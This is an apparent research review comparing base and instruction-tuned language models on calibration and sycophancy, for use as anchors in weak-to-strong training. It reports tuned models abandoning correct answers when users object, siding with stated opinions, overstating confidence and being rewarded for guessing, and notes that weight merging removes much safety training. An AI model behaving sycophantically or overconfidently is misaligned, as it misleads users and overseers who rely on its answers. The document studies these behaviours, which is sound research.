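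In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-8B, which was already post-trained, and trained it further on mathematics with a reward for correctness alone. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Whether its calibration got worse depends on the measure. Across five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.31 to 0.25. Ma and colleagues prefer a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and this rose from 0.31 to 0.36. By the formula they give, it can never be larger than ECE, so they must have scaled it differently. The rise in confidence is therefore better supported than the loss of calibration.

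Benchmark scoring creates a similar incentive. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. Guessing can then raise a model's score but never lower it, so a developer who tunes a model to do well on these benchmarks rewards it for guessing.

Reward models also tend to favor confident wording. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached either a high or a low confidence score to the same response and had several reward models compare the two versions. All of them tended to favor the high-confidence version, some much more strongly than others. Models trained with RLHF also overstated their confidence on all five datasets. These results concern stated confidence, whereas a KL penalty uses the model's probabilities, and a model could learn to sound more confident without its probabilities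 changing much.

The idealised formula for preference tuning suggests that the probabilities would change too. If the base model gives two answers equal probability and 70% of raters prefer one of them, tuning with β = 0.25 multiplies that answer's odds by (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30, which raises its probability to 0.97. That is calibrated only if answers with 70% support are correct 97% of the time. Strong tuning can therefore make the model overconfident even when the raters are usually right.

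None of this explains why calibration worsens during SFT, which uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. One possible cause is synthetic data, which Zhu and colleagues (2023) identified as one of the main drivers of miscalibration, according to the summary in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. A stronger model can give correct, confident answers to questions that the model in training can't answer, so imitating those answers may teach the weaker model to be more confident than its knowledge justifies. The Olmo 2 results would fit this explanation but don't test it.

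Tuned models are also more confident in answers that the chat format presents as their own. In the same study, researchers showed six tuned models a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in that case, by 8 to 22 points.

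The models gave the four options of a single question a total confidence of 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as their own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Sycophancy would produce the opposite pattern, since a model that mainly deferred to users would be more confident in the user's answer. A developer who asks a tuned anchor to judge candidate labels can easily reduce this overconfidence by moving the candidate answer to the user's turn, though the totals remain well above 100%.

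### Does training for sycophancy damage calibration?

If approval were the main cause of overconfidence, rewarding a model for agreeing with people should directly damage its calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, using prompts that contained planted wrong answers. The reward was +1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording. After 750 training steps, Sahoo measured the model's calibration on 1,000 MMLU questions.

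The training didn't cause the calibration collapse that the paper's title describes. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). A control model that Sahoo fine-tuned on correct trivia answers had an ECE of 0.099.

The result is weak evidence either way. The training was short and the model resisted it. In a check before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo also describes the starting model as raw pretrained weights in one place and instruction-tuned in another, so the study can't show what the same reward would do to a true base model. The MMLU questions contained no planted answers, so a model that had learned to agree only with stated opinions would look normal on them, as it would on a weak-to-strong task without cues.

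Sahoo then fitted a correction on 200 questions with known answers. The correction resembles temperature scaling but can also shift probability from one option to another. On the remaining plain questions, it cut the sycophantically trained model's error from 0.107 to 0.042 and the starting model's from 0.101 to 0.060.

### Scoring the tuned model's answers with the base model

Correct answers are what weak-to-strong training lacks, which makes repairs that don't need them attractive. Tan and colleagues propose two that take confidence from the base model. The simpler one, BaseCal-ReEval, works as follows:

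1. The tuned model answers the question.
2. The base model receives the question and that answer as a single text.
3. For each token of the answer, the base model gives the probability it would have assigned to that token, given everything before it.
4. The average of these probabilities is the confidence in the answer.

If an answer has three tokens and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the confidence is 0.7.

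This requires running a second model on every answer. BaseCal-Proj avoids most of that computation by using hidden states, the lists of numbers inside a network from which its last layer computes the next-token probabilities. Tan and colleagues ran both models on the same answers to up to 10,000 questions and trained a linear map to turn the tuned model's final hidden states into the base model's. After that, only the tuned model has to run in full. The map converts its hidden states, the base model's last layer turns them into probabilities, and the average of those probabilities is the confidence. The success of such a simple map suggests that tuning leaves much of the information about confidence inside the network.

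For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two methods gave these errors, alongside a temperature that the researchers fitted to correct answers from each dataset:

| Questions | ECE, tuned model's own probabilities | ReEval | Proj | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| MMLU | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| WebQuestions | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Natural Questions | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
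| SQuAD | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

On TriviaQA and MMLU, the base model restores nearly all the lost calibration without using any correct answers. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, it removes a little under half of the calibration error, and the remaining error is large. The error for the tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B also stayed above 0.2 on both datasets. SQuAD may be an unfair test, because its questions were written about particular passages and the prompt contained only the question. This concern doesn't apply to Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries.

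Temperature scaling did much better on those datasets, but only when fitted to correct answers from the same dataset. When Tan and colleagues fitted the temperature for Llama on one dataset and applied it to another, the error was 0.09 higher on average than with a temperature fitted to the second dataset. The projection's error barely changed.

The comparison also includes DACA, an earlier method by Luo and colleagues (2025) that combines the two ideas. It takes the multiple-choice questions on which both models choose the same answer and finds the single temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's. On MMLU, applying this temperature removed between 56% and 77% of the calibration error in the three tuned models, so most of their overconfidence on multiple choice behaves like an error of scale.

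On a yes-or-no question, BaseCal gives the repaired anchor exactly the base model's beliefs, because the base model's probability for the tuned model's answer also fixes its probability for the other answer. The tuned model contributes nothing. For claim B in the earlier example, the repaired belief would be the base model's 0.55. BaseCal offers something new only when answers are free-form, because the tuned model can then produce an answer that the base model would rarely have written.

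### Merging the weights

Hu and colleagues restore calibration by blending the two models. If $t$ is the tuned model's share, each weight of the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + t\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

Their main experiments use spherical interpolation, which moves along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but the results are almost identical. The procedure needs no training and can run without a graphics processor. For Gemma-3-27B, it gives:

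| Tuned model's share, $t$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 49.4% | 0.04 | 20.3% |
| 0.3 | 51.4% | 0.16 | 40.7% |
| 0.5 | 51.9% | 0.22 | 51.9% |
| 0.8 | 50.6% | 0.31 | 75.6% |
| 0.9 | 49.8% | 0.34 | 77.6% |
| 1 (tuned) | 47.8% | 0.48 | 80.6% |

The half-and-half blend is more accurate than either parent model and has less than half the tuned model's calibration error. It follows instructions much less reliably than the tuned model, but this matters less for an anchor than for a chatbot because an anchor only has to supply probabilities.

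The best share depends on the model. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy peaked at a share of 0.4 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. At a share of 0.9, Llama-3.1-8B kept its full tuned accuracy while its ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.06, almost the base model's level. Hu and colleagues suggest a default of 0.5 for larger models, but finding a better value requires questions with known answers.

On MMLU-Pro, the base model is still better calibrated than every Gemma blend. The advantage of merging is that the blends are more accurate than the base model, though on some tasks the tuned model is much more accurate still. On the hardest MATH problems, an equal blend of the base and tuned Gemma-3-27B models scored 53%, compared with 25% for the base model and 63% for the tuned one. A developer could also apply temperature scaling after merging to remove much of the remaining overconfidence.

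Moving even slightly from the tuned model toward the base model removes most of the protection from safety training, long before the tuned share at which accuracy peaks. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic text where higher scores are safer, the tuned Gemma-3-12B scored 86.4 and its base model 43.2. The score fell to 58.2 at a tuned share of 0.9 and matched the base model's at 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 82.8 to 58.1 at 0.9. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

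Hu and colleagues argue that a merged model is at least as safe as its base model, which anyone can already download. Their figures don't quite support this, because all the Qwen blends scored slightly below the base model on ToxiGen. When a blend is used as an anchor, the risk depends on what the student produces. A student that only labels statements as true or false can produce little toxic text, but one that writes replies could become somewhat more toxic if a KL penalty holds it near the blend.

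### Where base models are poorly calibrated

The evidence that base models are well calibrated comes mostly from short answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, asking for a single word, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. They sampled several responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any of the three styles.

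Their theory predicted this. To correct its confidence in an answer, a model has to shift probability from the first token onwards, so it must be able to predict its answer before it starts writing. It can do that for a capital city, but usually not for the result of a long calculation it hasn't done yet. The case for a base anchor is therefore strongest when the label is short and needs no working. On problems that take reasoning, the developer has to choose between an immediate answer, which is often wrong but may have calibrated confidence, and a reasoned answer, whose confidence is unreliable.

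Calibration also depends on how a developer asks for confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* asked six base models to rate proposed answers to MMLU questions. Their calibration errors ranged from 0.02 to 0.19 when confidence was the probability of the word "true", and from 0.17 to 0.52 when the models had to state a percentage. This is a reason to use a base model's probabilities and ignore its stated confidence, but not a reason to choose a tuned anchor, because the tuned models did worse in every case.

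Ma and colleagues found calibration errors above 0.3 on competition mathematics in every "base model" they tested. However, they use the term for a model before their own reinforcement learning, and the ones they name, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already been through post-training. The finding shows how overconfident tuned models can be on mathematics, but it isn't reliable evidence about raw base models.

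### Calibration on the labels being trained

An anchor needs to be calibrated on the questions the student is learning from, and a good score on MMLU doesn't guarantee that. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument applies to a dataset only if similar questions make up a reasonable part of the pretraining text. That is probably true of quiz questions but probably not of judging which of two chatbot replies people will prefer. A base model's confidence can be far off even on ordinary factual questions, such as those in Natural Questions.

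An anchor can also be well calibrated on average but miscalibrated on the questions where it matters most. Suppose an anchor is 80% confident on each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right, so its ECE is zero. It gets 720 of the 800 ordinary questions right, but only 80 of the 200 about popular misconceptions. Now suppose the weak supervisor gets 140 of those 200 right, with a well-calibrated confidence of 70% in each answer. Under the product rule with λ = 1, the anchor's 80% outweighs the supervisor's 70% whenever they disagree, so the student also gets only 80 of the 200 right. No single temperature fixes this, because one high enough for the supervisor to outweigh the anchor on the misconceptions would also let it outweigh the anchor on the ordinary questions, where the anchor is right 90% of the time.

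A well-calibrated anchor can still be uninformative. An anchor that assigns 50% to each answer on every yes-or-no question is perfectly calibrated if half the answers are "yes", but under the product rule the student ends up with a copy of the weak labels. A base anchor may have this problem on hard mathematics, where its uncertainty may be appropriate but add little information. A tuned anchor that is right more than twice as often could be the better choice there, once temperature scaling has reduced its confidence.

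To check calibration, a developer needs some correct answers to questions like those in the training set, sorted by type so that a weakness on one type is visible. If people can't reliably judge the hardest questions, those answers will tend to come from easier ones, and a temperature fitted to them may not work for the hardest. BaseCal and DACA don't need correct answers because they use the base model's confidence as the reference, but this makes them wrong wherever that confidence is wrong.

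## Are instruction-tuned models more sycophantic than their base models?

A developer can correct much of a tuned model's overconfidence by rescaling its log-odds, but rescaling doesn't remove a bias towards answers people like to hear. If post-training creates that bias, the base model has a clear advantage as an anchor. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether post-training does create it.

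Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with short biographies in which a fictional person stated an opinion and then asked a question about it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the large pretrained models already tended to agree with the person, and that RLHF neither strengthened nor weakened the tendency. The blogger nostalgebraist found it odd that a model trained only to predict text would expect so much agreement, and in 2023 ran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models. Two of them sided with the person 53% to 57% of the time, depending on the exact prompt, where 50% is neutral. Among OpenAI's models, only the later instruction-tuned ones clearly agreed.

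Readers of the re-analysis wondered whether the model that Perez and colleagues described as having zero steps of RLHF was a plain base model, because in earlier work at Anthropic the model had already learned to imitate a polite, helpful assistant before RLHF began. Perez replied that the paper had not used this step. Another reader suggested that a base model's agreement should depend heavily on the prompt, because people agree with each other on some websites and argue on others. No one in the exchange explained the difference.

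### Lead and push

Yao and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the usual measure, the flip rate, which is the share of correct answers that a model abandons after a suggestion. It mixes two quantities. The first is the model's lead, or how far it favours its own answer $a$ over the suggested answer $x$ before anyone suggests anything:

$$\text{lead} = \log p(a) - \log p(x)$$

The second is the push, the part of the lead that the suggestion $s$ takes away:

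$$\text{push} = \text{lead} - \bigl[\log p(a \mid s) - \log p(x \mid s)\bigr]$$

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and a rival answer 0.1. Its lead, measured as the log of the ratio, is log 8, or 2.08. A user then suggests the rival, and the probabilities change to 0.5 and 0.4. The lead falls to 0.22, a push of 1.86 toward the rival. A flip rate would miss this effect because it counts only changed answers, and the model still prefers its own.

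A model can flip to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A push of 2.5 flips a base model with a lead of 2, but a push of 5 doesn't flip a tuned model with a lead of 8. The tuned model looks less sycophantic if we count flips, but more sycophantic if we measure the push, because the suggestion moved it twice as far.

### Claims in the prompt

Yao and colleagues measured both quantities in 13 checkpoints of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from five lineages. These are OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu 3 (which starts from the Llama-3.1 base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets, first with no suggestion and then with a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. The researchers wrote 40 such sentences, varying who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how strongly they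 put it. They read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, so no judge had to interpret the replies.

Post-training made the median lead two to twenty times larger. Accuracy changed by only a few percentage points on three of the datasets and by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Within any one model, the push from a given sentence varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers. The lead varied much more, so the flip rate mostly reflected the lead. Tuned models flipped less often than their base models in this test mostly because their leads were larger, not because the suggestions moved them less.

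The base models already distinguished between sources. Yao and colleagues ranked the sentences by how much each one moved the model and made ten comparisons, such as whether a professor's claim moved the model more than a claim by a stranger who is nearly always wrong. They repeated these for five pairs of base and released models on four datasets. In 196 of the 200 cases, the same sentence had the stronger effect on both models. Tuned models therefore inherit their deference to claims in the prompt from their base models.

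Much of that push is priming. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, produced between half and all of the push of the professor's statement. In base models, the unreliable stranger's statement had about the same effect as this mention, while a professor's or the user's statement pushed about one unit of log-odds more than the mention. Post-training widened that gap to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the Llama lineage.

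Tuned models were better at discounting the stranger who is almost always wrong, which could matter to a developer who shows an anchor the weak label. No base model discounted that stranger by more than 0.6 log-odds relative to the bare mention, even at 70 or 72 billion parameters. In the chat format, the tuned Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion parameters or more discounted the stranger by about four log-odds, although tuned Llama-3.1 70B did so by only 0.7. A warning that the supervisor is unreliable might therefore help a large tuned anchor but do very little for a base one.

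One result seems to point the other way. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found that four of five base models flipped their answers on only 0.2% to 4% as many questions as their tuned versions did. However, these figures compare raw counts, which also depend on how many questions each model answered correctly to begin with.

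### What a larger lead protects

In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) applied the same distinction to 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question offered the correct answer and one plausible wrong answer, and they kept only questions the model answered correctly without pressure. They then added eight kinds of pressure towards the wrong answer. An expert's endorsement flipped 55% of answers on average, and a user's belief flipped 17% to 47%, depending on how sure the user claimed to be. Five control prompts, such as one with a user who claimed to be a professor but endorsed no answer, flipped fewer than 1%.

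On questions that both the base and the tuned model answered correctly, tuning increased the true answer's lead by a median of 10.75 log-odds and the push by a median of 2.67. The lead grew more than the push, and the flip rate fell from 23.3% to 16.3%.

The scale of the log-odds explains part of this, since the tuned models' leads were spread 3.9 times as widely as the base models'. But multiplying all of a model's log-odds by the same number enlarges leads and pushes equally without changing which answers flip, so scale alone can't explain why flips became rarer. When De Marez and colleagues divided each model's figures by its own spread, the tuned models' leads were still larger by 1.10 standard deviations, while the difference in push was too small to distinguish from zero. Tuning seems to make a model more confident about facts it gets right, but no less suggestible at a given level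 of confidence.

The benefit of tuning depends on model size. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pairs of base and tuned models on their worst-case flip rate, the highest rate under any kind of pressure. The tuned model had the lower rate in 17 pairs, including almost all of the larger ones. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. Among models below 7 billion parameters, the median increase from tuning was 42 percentage points, and the median decrease was 9. The paired analysis uses only 87 distinct questions, so these figures are less precise than one would expect from the number of models.

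For a developer who uses the model as an anchor, flips are again not quite the right measure, because a KL penalty passes on whatever lead remains after the push. Take a question with two possible answers whose text contains a false suggestion, and a weak label that gives the same false answer a probability of 0.8. The label's log-odds against the truth are 1.39. With the product rule and λ = 1, three invented anchors give these results:

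| Anchor | Lead | Push | Lead that remains | Student's probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Tuned | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.83 |
| Tuned, with a temperature of 4 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

None of the anchors flips, but only the uncorrected tuned model keeps the student from adopting the false answer. De Marez and colleagues warn that training a model to be less overconfident could weaken its resistance to pressure. Temperature scaling doesn't change whether the anchor itself flips, but as the last row shows, it can still remove the student's protection. Whether that is a loss depends on how often the anchor is right. Yao and colleagues note that a large lead also protects a model's wrong answers from correction. De Marez and colleagues' comparison excludes wrong answers by design.

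### Objections after the answer

The comparison changes in conversation. Yao and colleagues let each model answer a question and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. They sorted the questions into fifths by the size of the lead to compare models on answers held equally firmly.

With correct answers grouped into fifths by the model's certainty, base models abandoned at most 20% of the answers in each fifth, except for Qwen2.5's base model in its two least certain fifths. They abandoned almost none in their most certain fifth. The released instruction-tuned models abandoned more than half of their least certain correct answers, and Llama-3.1's tuned model abandoned nearly all of them. Even for their most certain correct answers, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52%. Every tuned checkpoint abandoned correct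 answers more often than its base model at every level of certainty.

Only three base models support this result, because the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. The base models also had to answer in a chat format they had not been trained to use. Yao and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Genadi and colleagues (2026), where base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers under a similar challenge.

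When the user's reply named a wrong answer, the tuned models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came before the question, they had switched on only 12% to 52%. Most of the tuned models switched from firmly held answers almost as often as from loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because firmly held answers should be harder to change if the models were weighing evidence. The tuned Qwen2.5 was an exception, switching on only about a quarter of its firmest answers. Llama-3.1's base model switched on about half of its answers however firmly it held them, while Mistral's base model switched on none of its firmest ones.

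Sycophancy matters if a developer asks an anchor for its own answer, then shows it the weak supervisor's label and invites it to reconsider. Most instruction-tuned models would usually switch to that label. Developers can avoid this problem by taking the anchor's probabilities from the question alone, without showing it the label.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that models yielded to user disagreement much more before post-training than after. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages on 240 short accounts of someone's behaviour. For each account, they wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and then had the user disagree. They also included a neutral remark as a control, which was necessary because OLMo 3 7B abandoned 46% of the planted verdicts after a neutral remark at the end of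 its first stage of pretraining.

An opposing opinion raised OLMo 3's flip rate by 24 percentage points over that control at the end of the first stage. The effect was 59 points only 2,000 steps into mid-training, where the developers had added instruction data, and 54 points in the finished base model. Later training changed the effect by 15 points or less, lowering it in the ordinary assistant and raising it in the reasoning model. In Apertus, an open Swiss model, the effect stayed low until SFT raised it from 10 to 27 points. Across 29 lineages, the effect changed by a median of 11 points between the base and final models, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

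The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests differed. Yao and colleagues tested whether a model defends its own correct answer to a factual question. Huang and Cai's models had to defend a verdict they might never have given, so many may have favored it only slightly or not at all to begin with. Still, the OLMo 3 result is a reason for caution about released base models. If mid-training included instruction data, the base model may already have learned to give in as an assistant does, and a developer who wants an anchor not trained on such data might need a checkpoint from before mid-training.

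Huang and Cai also studied which questions a model yields on, and found that post-training mattered far more than pretraining. They predicted how strongly each final model would yield on each question, first from an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, then with that checkpoint's behaviour under pressure added. For the final Tülu 3 8B, adding the behaviour of its own preference-tuned checkpoint under pressure removed 85% of the error left by the first prediction. Adding the behaviour of a model that other developers had trained from the same base removed 19%, and adding the base model's behaviour removed at most 15% across six final models of this kind. Developers therefore can't assume that a tuned model yields on the same questions as its base, so they need to test each candidate anchor for sycophancy.

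### Sycophancy by training stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open families at every major stage of training. They used three existing benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model moves from a correct answer to an incorrect one after a rebuttal. The opinion test is the one from Perez and colleagues. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in advice, such as validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise. Higher scores mean more sycophancy:

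| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
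| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Opinion and social sycophancy rise sharply between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. Preference tuning then raises the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. In OLMo 3, agreement with opinions rises most during the last stage, reinforcement learning, which includes general chat as well as tasks with checkable answers.

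The base models' 71% to 72% on opinions is well above neutral, which supports Perez and colleagues' findings more than nostalgebraist's. On the questions about language-processing research that nostalgebraist used, the three base models scored 67% to 78%. Newer base models may have been trained on more chatbot conversations and instruction data than OpenAI's older ones. The methods also differ, since Yang and colleagues judged written replies and discarded those that took no clear side.

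The social scores for base models are less certain. Many of the base models' replies were incoherent, and the scores in the table come only from the 15% to 48% that a judge model accepted. In a related test of whether someone was at fault in a dispute, each base model gave almost the same verdict whatever the story. OLMo 3's base model sided with the writer 99.7% of the time and SmolLM3's did so 0.2% of the time, which reflects a preference for one label rather than an attitude to the user.

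On factual rebuttals, the base models score worst, apparently the opposite of what Yao and colleagues found. The prompts explain much of the difference. Every rebuttal in SycEval gives a wrong answer, often with invented reasons or a fake citation, and half of the rebuttals come before the question. Base models defer to claims like these in the prompt. When the rebuttal comes after the answer, the base model's prompt ends with "Revised Answer:", which strongly suggests that a different answer should follow. SycEval also has no neutral control, so it counts mere inconsistency in a base model's answers as sycophancy.

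The average also hides a large difference between the two kinds of question in the test, school mathematics and medicine:

| Model | Maths, base | Maths, SFT | Maths, final | Medical, base | Medical, SFT | Medical, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.6% | 37.0% | 25.2% | 66.1% | 86.0% | 80.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 76.8% | 46.9% | 60.6% | 84.1% | 86.7% | 81.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 54.6% | 27.6% | 24.6% | 61.2% | 79.6% | 71.9% |

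The tuned models' advantage comes from mathematics, where a model can rework the problem. On medical questions, two of the three final models accept false suggestions more often than their base models do. A tuned anchor may therefore resist false suggestions well when it can check the answer but poorly when it has to rely on recall.

Yang and colleagues also recorded how often a rebuttal moved a model from a wrong answer to the right one. The final models accepted 72% to 79% of these corrections, and the base models accepted 65% to 73%. In SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, the final model accepted true corrections much more often than false ones, whereas OLMo 3's base model accepted false corrections more often than true ones (78% against 66%). The comparison isn't exact, because models receive true corrections only on questions they first got wrong, but it suggests that tuning can teach something more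 useful than agreement.

To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues identified a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. In two of the three families, SFT data activated it about as strongly per example as preference data. There were also 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. However, the direction is only loosely linked to sycophancy and may partly track a cheerful or personal style. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the datasets that activated it most strongly consist of mathematics problems about invented people, which contain little flattery.

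### The SFT checkpoint as a compromise

A developer who distrusts both candidates might use the SFT checkpoint, which follows instructions but has not been through preference tuning. This does little to reduce opinion or social sycophancy. In Yang and colleagues' tests of these, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned model in every case. It also gave in to medical rebuttals more often than either the base or the final model in all three families.

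It would help most with models that preference tuning has taught to give way to objections. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 questions that every model in the study answered correctly and challenged the answers in 11 ways, for example with "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". OLMo 3 7B abandoned 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after DPO, while Tülu 3 became slightly less likely to give way after DPO. In Yao and colleagues' test, too, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint gave way more than any other in its lineage, whereas OLMo-2 gave way more after each training stage.

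Blank and colleagues traced OLMo 3's increase to how its developers built the preference data. In about half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred response and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected response. When challenged, the large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give up a correct answer. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses reduced it to 0.6%. The data contained no clear examples of a model giving in to a false objection, and only 4% of it was multi-turn conversations.

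The idealised formula for preference tuning treats the reward as people's approval. Here, though, DPO learned the difference between two models, and that difference included sycophancy, so no human rater had to approve of agreement. Human approval can also enter earlier than the formula assumes, through the SFT data. Yang and colleagues point out that other companies' models wrote much of that data, and those models had themselves been preference-tuned. Skipping the preference stage therefore doesn't guarantee an anchor unaffected by human approval.

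The SFT checkpoint isn't a dependable midpoint on calibration either, since most of Olmo 2's calibration loss occurred during SFT. It is worth using when a developer has tested the later stages of a particular recipe and found that they made the model worse on inputs like those in the training set. Without that test, the developer may be passing over a finished model that is both more accurate and less sycophantic than the checkpoint.

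### Sycophancy on a labelling task

Most of these differences affect a weak-to-strong student only if something in the input triggers them:

| Kind of sycophancy | Base models | Tuned models | Would it affect a labelling task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a claim placed before the question | Present, and small leads make flips easy | Present, often with a larger push, but larger leads usually prevent more flips | Only if the input contains a claim, such as the weak label |
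| Giving up a correct answer after a bare objection | Uncommon in three of the base models tested, common in some smaller ones | Common, with large differences between recipes | Only if the developer challenges the anchor's answer |
| Giving up an answer when the user names another | Varies widely | 61% to 100% of correct answers in Yao and colleagues' test | Yes, if the anchor sees the weak label after answering |
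| Siding with a stated opinion | 71% to 72%, where 50% is neutral | 92% to 94% | Yes, if the text to label includes the user's opinions |
| Validating the user and avoiding direct advice | 41% to 53% | 74% to 87% | Unlikely for true-or-false labels, possible when judging or writing replies |

A task such as judging whether an isolated statement is true may involve none of these triggers, so the tuned model's larger lead is the difference that matters. When the task is to predict which chatbot reply people prefer, a tuned anchor's tendency to side with the user could easily affect its judgement. This might even make its predictions more accurate, if the raters share that tendency.

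These benchmarks measure how a model responds to a person's view, so they would not detect a tendency to give popular or pleasing answers regardless of that view. The evidence also comes mostly from small open models. Yang and colleagues tested nothing larger than 8 billion parameters, and De Marez and colleagues tested nothing larger than 32 billion. Yao and colleagues repeated some of their single-turn tests on models with up to 72 billion and found that the base models' leads stayed small and post-training still enlarged them. Larger models may be better in some situations and worse in others. De Marez and colleagues found that larger tuned models resist a false claim in the prompt better, but Blank and colleagues found that larger ones often give way more when a user challenges an answer they have already given.

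## Does training on approval change what a model believes or only what it says?

Sycophancy benchmarks record a model's answers, so they can't show why a tuned model repeats a popular falsehood. Training on approval may have changed the model's internal estimate of what is true, or only the answer it gives. In the second case, the tuned model still contains the better estimate, and a developer might be able to read it from inside the network.

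In a KL penalty, a model's beliefs are simply its output probabilities. Researchers who study the inside of networks use the word for an internal signal that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, combine this signal with two tests of behaviour. Suppose a tuned model asserts that people use only 10% of their brains:

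| Test | If only the statement changed | If the belief changed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal truth score of the claim | Stays on the false side | Moves towards the true side |
| Telling the model that many experts disagree | It withdraws the claim | It defends the claim |
| Asking a question whose answer depends on the claim | It reasons from the truth | It reasons from the claim |

The challenge test needs a control, because tuned models often withdraw correct answers too. A withdrawal is evidence about what a model believes only if the same model withdraws true statements less often than false ones.

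### Finding a truth direction

As a model reads a statement, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers that gives true statements high scores and false ones low scores. One simple way to get the weights is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones:

$$t = \text{mean}(h_{\text{true}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{false}})$$

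The probe then assigns probability $\sigma(h \cdot t)$ that a statement with activations $h$ is true, where σ turns log-odds into a probability. If the average activations are (2, 1) for true statements and (−1, 1) for false ones, then $t$ is (3, 0). A new statement with activations (1, 5) gets a score of 3, or a probability of 0.95. The second activation has no effect because its average is the same for true and false statements.

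A probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers steer the model by adding the direction $t$ to its activations for a false statement, then check whether it now calls the statement true. To find out whether post-training has changed the direction, they compute $t$ in the base model and use it to probe and steer the tuned one.

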